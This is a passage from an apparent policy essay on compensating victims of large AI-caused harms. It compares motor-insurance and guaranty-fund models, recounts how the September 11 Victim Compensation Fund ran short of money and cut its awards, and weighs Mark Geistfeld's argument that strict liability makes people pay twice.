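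The British approach could protect victims well in a larger disaster. If a faulty update made thousands of cars crash on the same day and the software company could pay only 10% of the damage, the motor insurers would owe the injured people full compensation and bear the other 90%. Victims would share too little money only if the insurers also failed.

Extending this to general-purpose AI would be difficult. British drivers already have to buy insurance, but most businesses that use a language model don't have to insure against the harm it does. A car can be identified by its number plate, whereas a hospital might spend months finding out whose AI agent attacked it. The insurer would then need the developer's records to recover its money. Access to data is already a major concern for motor insurers, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*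 (2026).

### What if the insurer fails?

Victims would then rely on state guaranty funds, many of which cap a liability claim at $300,000 or $500,000. Suppose the $10 billion in the main example was insurance, and the law required injury claims to be paid first. A solvent insurer would pay each of the 10,000 injured people $1 million. If the insurer failed, a $300,000 cap would reduce the total to $3 billion.

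Even that may be optimistic, because the funds can collect only a limited percentage of other insurers' premiums each year, and a claimant usually has to use up any other insurance first. These limits suit the failure of an insurer with many small claims for things like burst pipes and car accidents.

An insurance mandate could include its own guaranty fund. In Germany, people injured by a driver whose motor insurer becomes insolvent can claim from a compensation fund, as Verkehrsopferhilfe's *Insolvency* explains. But a fund financed by AI insurers would be weak if only a few companies sold the cover and the same catastrophe hit them all.

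### How the September 11 fund ran short

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) eleven days after the attacks. It paid $7.049 billion to 5,560 claimants, an average of about $1.3 million each, before it closed in 2003 (Szymendera 2024, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*). Claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines and almost everyone else over the attacks. The fund had no overall cap, but it deducted life insurance and similar payments from each award.

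Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people who had fallen ill from the dust and debris. This time it set a cap of $2.775 billion, which it later raised to $7.375 billion. Payments were slow at first. By its second annual report, the fund had paid only 112 of tens of thousands of claims, totaling $27 million, according to ISHN's *Delay angers advocates, but administrators point to missing documentation*.

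By February 2019 the fund was running out of money. It had awarded nearly $5 billion on more than 21,000 claims and had about $2 billion left for 19,000 undecided claims and amendments (VCF 2019). That was roughly $105,000 for each, less than half the earlier average. People could also keep filing for almost two more years.

Forecasting the number of claims had proved very difficult. The VCF's *Seventh Annual Status Report* shows that the fund's usual method predicted 4,596 more claims before the December 2020 deadline. The fund considered this unrealistic, because 4,251 had arrived in January 2019 alone. Many people had rushed to file after the fund warned of possible cuts.

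Rupa Bhattacharyya, the special master who ran the fund, judged that the fairest option was to cut every undecided award by a percentage. She halved awards on claims filed by 1 February 2019. She cut awards on later claims by 70%, according to 9/11 Health Watch's *911 Health Statement on Cuts to Compensation For Those Injured by 9/11* (2019), although VCF's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) gives 75%. WABC's *9/11 Victim Compensation Fund to cut payments to sick first responders, families* (2019) quotes her as calling the decision "horribly unfair". People with earlier awards kept them in full, so two equally sick people could receive very different amounts depending on when the fund decided their claims.

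Congress removed the cap that July and extended the deadline to 2090. *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* (2019) reported that by September the fund had restored $193.7 million to nearly 1,700 people. By the end of 2025, the reopened fund had awarded $16.8 billion, more than twice the old cap, to more than 71,000 people, according to VCF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). About 900 new claims were still arriving each month. The average wait for an award in 2021 was 12 months, which WSHU's *The 9/11 Victim Compensation Fund lessened wait times* (2022) described as an improvement.

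An AI fund with a fixed amount of money could run into the same problem. If it paid the injured people in the main example 25% straight away, it would have nothing left when another $10 billion of injury claims appeared five years later. If it expected those claims, it could pay the first victims 20% and hold back $2 billion to pay later victims the same share. If the later claims never came, the fund could use that money to top up the first victims' payments.

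The September 11 fund probably handles causation better than a court would. It relies mostly on a government health programme, which uses a person's exposure to judge whether the attacks caused their illness. Someone who did search and rescue work at the World Trade Center in the first four days needs at least four hours there. Someone who was only present in Lower Manhattan then, and avoided the dust cloud, needs at least 20 hours. The programme considers people who fall short case by case.

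In the toxin example, a rule like this could cover all 500 real victims, but it might also cover the 1,000 people who would have fallen ill anyway, which would triple the cost. The September 11 fund also limits its costs by paying nothing for mental illness. Its administrative costs were low, at 2.7% of awards up to the end of 2018.

Victims of an AI catastrophe couldn't count on Congress to rescue them in the same way. Tran asks whether governments should use public money to cover the risks of a private technology whose public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines. The September 11 claimants also included rescue workers, whom politicians of both parties wanted to help.

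### Would strict liability make people pay twice?

Many victims already have insurance of their own, and the law professor Mark Geistfeld thinks this weakens the case for strict liability. He is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so courts may take notice of his views. In an article that The ALI Adviser summarises, he accepts that strict liability might make AI products safer when negligence is hard to prove. But he objects that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Customers then pay twice, through their health premiums and through higher product prices.

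Suppose a household robot has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing its owner a $100,000 medical bill, an expected cost of $10 a year. The owner's health insurance covers the bill. Under strict liability the manufacturer has to cover it too, so it raises its price by $15 a year, $10 for the expected bill and $5 for lawyers and administration. If the insurer recovers the bill from the manufacturer and passes on the full saving, the owner's premium falls by $10 and the owner pays $5 more a year overall. If the insurer doesn't lower the premium, the owner pays $15 more. Strict liability helps the owner only if the extra safety and any extra compensation are worth more than this added cost.

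Geistfeld's argument works well for robot owners, but it's much weaker for people who bought nothing from the developer. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, the patients haven't paid a higher price for the agent. Strict liability gives them a claim that the developer's customers and shareholders pay for. Patients may still pay a little indirectly if the hospital uses AI and its suppliers raise their prices. As more businesses come to depend on AI, the argument will apply to more people.

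Health insurance also leaves large gaps. It doesn't replace lost earnings or compensate a family for a death, and millions of Americans are uninsured. In the main example, each injured person loses $4 million and receives at most $1 million from the fund, so few of them would collect twice for the same loss.

A legislature could reduce the duplication without giving up strict liability by deducting health insurance payments from what the developer owes, but then the developer would pay for less of the harm and have less reason to prevent it. The German order avoids this when money is short, because the developer and its insurers still pay the full $10 billion and the health insurers collect only after the injured people have been paid.
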